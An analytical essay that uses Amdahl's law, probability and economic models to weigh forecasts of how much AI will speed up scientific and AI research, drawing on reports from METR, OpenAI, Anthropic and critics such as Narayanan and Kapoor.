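Suppose that a project spends 60% of its time on thinking, which includes reading, planning and interpreting results, and 40% on running experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes

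0.6/10 + 0.4 = 0.46

of the time it used to, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast (1/0.46). Even if thinking took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4). Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it.

The 60% is only an illustration, and the ceiling depends heavily on it. If thinking takes 90% of the time, the ceiling is 10, and if it takes 20%, the ceiling is 1.25. After the tenfold speed-up in the example, experiments take up 87% of the remaining time (0.4/0.46). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own researchers, describes the same effect, in which the tasks hardest to automate take up more of people's time and become the bottleneck as AI takes over more of the work.

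In the model, thinking and experiments never overlap, and better thinking doesn't change which experiments people run. The second assumption is doubtful, since much of the point of thinking is to avoid useless experiments. If better planning let the team skip half of its experiments, the project would take 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.26 of the original time and go about 3.8 times as fast. Something similar could happen in medicine. About 12% of drug candidates win approval, so companies need about eight for each new drug. If a better understanding of disease doubled that rate, they would need about four, even if every trial took as long as before.

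### If nobody knows which trial will work

It is tempting to conclude that if discovery depends a lot on luck, AI can't speed it up much. But suppose that each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and that neither people nor AI can tell beforehand which one will work. The chance of at least one success in *n* trials is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each independent trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a discovery, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with 100 trials and about 63% with 1,000. The discovery becomes likely even though researchers are no better at predicting which trial will succeed. A large role for luck therefore doesn't by itself imply slow progress.

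How much AI can speed up research depends on how long each trial takes and how many trials researchers can run at once. If each trial takes a month and a laboratory can run only one at a time, 1,000 trials take 83 years. If it can run 100 at a time, they take ten months. AlphaEvolve can score a new program automatically, but the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib will take about three years, however clever the drug's design.

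This model also makes generous assumptions. It treats the trials as independent, but 1,000 ideas that come in groups of ten near-copies amount to only 100 trials, which brings the chance of success back down to about 10%. This is a real concern because Bisht and colleagues found that leading AI models tend to suggest similar hypotheses. The model also assumes constant odds, but they may get worse as people use up the easier ideas. If the odds fall to 1 in 10,000, 1,000 trials again give only about a 10% chance.

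The model also assumes that researchers can tell successes from failures. Suppose a quick test catches every real success but wrongly passes 1% of the failures. In 1,000 trials we would expect one real success and ten false ones, and researchers would have to follow up all 11. If each follow-up takes a year of laboratory work, speeding up the test hardly helps. Mathematicians who use a proof checker mostly avoid this problem.

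### Can more labour make up for limited computing power?

Economists who study this question ask how easily one input to research can replace another. In AI research, the main inputs are labour, from people or AI agents, and computing power ("compute") for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute, like extra drivers without extra lorries. The higher σ is, the more extra researchers can achieve by thinking harder about the experiments that existing compute allows.

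In a standard formula, if compute stays the same and the amount of research labour rises by a factor of *k*, then

acceleration = (0.6 × k^ρ + 0.4)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the earlier example. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.6/k + 0.4), which is Amdahl's law again. When σ is 1, the acceleration is k^0.6.

| σ | Ten times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
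|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 39 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 5.3 | 41 | No ceiling |

When σ is below 1, the acceleration always has a ceiling, but that ceiling rises very quickly as σ approaches 1. The table also suggests why people can make such different forecasts from the same evidence. With ten times the labour, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 give accelerations of 2.2 to 5.3 times, which would be hard to tell apart in messy data. With 100 times the labour, the same values give accelerations of 2.5 to 41 times.

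Estimates of σ also vary widely. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Its basic model puts σ at about 2.6, which implies no ceiling. A second version, which allows for the possibility that useful experiments must grow with the leading AI models, puts σ at about zero, which implies that extra labour alone achieves nothing. With data from only four companies, it is hard to say which version is better.

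Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the world, has argued for the higher end. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he doubts that estimates of σ from ordinary industries apply to AI research, partly because clever researchers can learn more from the same compute by running smaller or more efficient experiments. OpenAI, for example, used scaling laws fitted to small models to predict GPT-4's loss. But if Gundlach's team is right about the transformer, small experiments can miss the most important improvements.

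OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a follow-up from November 2026, provides some indirect evidence. It reports what research staff said they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If doubling both staff and compute would double a team's output, losing 30% of the compute alone would cut output by at most 30%. By that reasoning, the typical researcher thinks the agents make the team at most about 1.4 times as productive (1/0.7).

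That is a lot for tools that were far less useful a year earlier, but it isn't a revolution. But the question was hypothetical, and people may be bad at guessing how much their team would lose. When OpenAI asked 28 researchers a different question, 27 preferred its newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help together with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

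### A century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one of the best-known optimistic forecasts in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold acceleration. He accepted that cells and patients take time to respond, but he thought that most progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, many of them new tools or techniques, and that greatly increasing the number of talented researchers could make the rate of these discoveries at least ten times higher.

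Amodei's forecast therefore depends on talent, not luck or equipment, being what limits major discoveries. He argues that the same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than random search, and that many could have been made years earlier. He cites CRISPR, which biologists found in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool.

His argument from long delays seems better to me than his argument from repeated success. Simkin's simulations show that a few scientists can collect several of the most-cited papers even when everyone is equally able, so repeated success is only modest evidence of skill. Long delays are harder to explain away, but part of the delay with CRISPR came from a shortage of data, because biologists couldn't recognise that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses until they had sequenced enough viruses to compare it with.

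The time experiments take also limits how much AI can speed up research. If experiments take 40% of research time, a tenfold speedup requires AI to cut experiment time by three-quarters, even if thinking becomes instantaneous (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1). AI could do this by choosing experiments better, running more of them in parallel, or inventing faster instruments. Amodei's emphasis on tools supports his forecast here, because people usually built the great scientific instruments on purpose. But a tenfold speedup would still require one of these improvements on a large scale.

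Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their argument depends more on the quantity of research effort than on genius. The number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas AI research effort could multiply many times over in a few years. They expect this growth to outweigh the diminishing returns.

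MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument can therefore hold even if luck plays a large role in discovery. If discovery mostly takes blind trial, a vast number of AI researchers could try a vast number of things. This requires either that trials stay cheap enough for their number to keep up with the number of researchers, or that σ is high enough for extra researchers to make up for a shortage of trials. That is plausible for software and mathematics, but medicine would need far more laboratories, robots and willing patients.

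Some recent forecasts are faster still, but they are mainly about AI research itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. thezvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. AI experiments run on computers, so these forecasts mostly depend on compute not being the bottleneck and don't require drug trials or telescopes to get any faster.

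### Why more research might not mean more progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI could slow science down. In *Could AI slow science?*, they start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the available measures progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, when Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s through the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, even though far more people were doing research by then.

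One explanation is that ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't convinced, since new tools keep opening up new fields with easy problems. They suspect that the sheer number of papers is part of the problem. Scientists can read only so much, so they fall back on work that is already famous, and a new idea that departs from it may get no attention. If so, AI that helps everyone write more papers will make the problem worse.

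Forecasts depend heavily on which of these explanations is right. The number of papers has grown roughly 6% a year, doubling about every 12 years. If harder problems have been cancelling out that growth, a sudden tenfold rise in research effort should still speed up progress, because problems don't get ten times harder overnight. If overproduction is to blame, the same rise could slow progress down. The record of steady progress fits both explanations, so it isn't enough by itself to refute forecasts that AI will speed up progress.

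Narayanan and Kapoor's other main worry is that AI could improve predictions without improving understanding. Astronomers could predict the planets' positions well using a model that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so better predictions alone would never have led them to the right theory. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a model on ten million planetary orbits. It learned to predict orbits very well but did not learn the law of gravity behind them. BACON, however, found Kepler's third law from a table of a few planets because it was designed to search for a formula.

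The premise here is that human attention and understanding are the bottleneck and that AI can't do without them. This was reasonable for the models of July 2025, when the essay appeared, but a commenter objected that the optimists mean future AI that is very different. An AI system that could read and check every paper would ease the shortage of attention. The mathematics of 2026 also counts against the idea that AI needs people to understand each step. Cogentic's proof, for example, came first, and Carlo Pagano understood it soon afterward.

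Gans offers a more mixed forecast. In his economic model, AI can reliably answer questions that are close enough to known facts. If researchers know how a drug works at 10 mg and 50 mg, AI can predict the effect of 30 mg, but not 100 mg. When AI's range beyond known facts is very short, scientists ignore it. When the range is moderate, they choose less ambitious questions so that AI can use the answers. They become more ambitious than before only when the range is long. Gans assumes that AI can't produce new knowledge outside existing domains, which was a common view in early 2025 but looks much weaker now. He may still be right that somewhat better AI can have the opposite effect from much better AI.

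### How much of the thinking can AI do?

Amodei's and Forethought's forecasts both depend on AI taking over a large share of the thinking. The non-profit METR tests this by measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling about every four months. The November 2026 update adds much longer tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

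The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, including tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

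It is also unclear how much progress each doubling of the time horizon represents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models have already passed the easy stretch, so their recent progress is, if anything, more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

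These tasks have answers that someone can check, so they mostly test Simon's kind of search, which has a stated goal and a clear stopping rule. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them. METR also tried some tasks that need more judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This is evidence against the most important part of Amodei's premise, since major discoveries usually need someone to decide what is worth doing.

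In OpenAI's November figures, which are for real work, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. Naam estimates that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Real tasks often come with vague instructions and depend on a company's own messy systems. But OpenAI warns that its researchers have changed which tasks they give the agents. The success rate will understate progress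 if researchers assign harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly. I would trust OpenAI's figures more than METR's for measuring how much work AI does now, and METR's more for measuring how fast AI is improving.

OpenAI also asked who had the main ideas behind its latest models. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who handled the first stage of training credited people with all the core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one said Codex had supplied key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety still credited people with every idea they named. AI thus does a much larger share of the work in testing ideas than in coming up with them, though one researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage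 for long.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Forecasters mainly want to know how much AI speeds up the whole research process. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic investigating this. It reported in November 2026 that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

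Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. Those using its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Amdahl's law can reconcile the two figures if we assume, for simplicity, that AI caused all of the acceleration. If it makes some of the work 12 times faster and the whole 1.9 times faster, that work must have taken about 52% of the time. Even if AI did that work instantly, the whole would be only about 2.1 times faster, so Anthropic would already be close to the limit.

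But staff may be exaggerating how much AI speeds up their work. If AI makes the work 3 times faster, the work it helps with must have taken about 71% of the time, and the ceiling on the speedup is about 3.5 times. Smaller true gains would therefore leave more room for further acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, so we can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth. The ceiling could also rise, since AI may learn to do the parts it can't help with yet.

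METR looked for bottlenecks directly and saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. This is important evidence for the fast forecasts, but outsiders can't check it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as admitting that it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and that Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI calls compute a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

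OpenAI's own progress also looks less dramatic. Its version of a similar index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 1.2 times as fast, though the comparison probably understates any acceleration because the two periods overlap. Over much the same time, the work done by OpenAI's agents rose far more, increasing 11-fold per researcher between May and October. A large increase in activity can evidently come with a fairly small increase in progress, at least at first.

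All of these figures come from AI companies, where experiments are programs run in data centres. In chemistry or medicine, a single test can take months or years.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists' untested hypotheses are piling up, as Amdahl's law predicts. This supports the view that experiments are the main limit. It is a particular problem for Amodei's forecast, because biologists don't need more ideas when they already have more than they can test.

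Scientists could still use better hypotheses. Suppose AI could pick out a tenth of the backlog that contained half of the hypotheses that would succeed. Scientists who tested only that tenth would make five times as many discoveries per experiment, even if no experiment ran faster. In Simonton's terms, this would be a gain in sightedness, and it would raise the limit that experiments place on the rate of discovery. Phase 2 drug trials are the closest test of this in medicine, and AI drugs have no clear advantage there yet.
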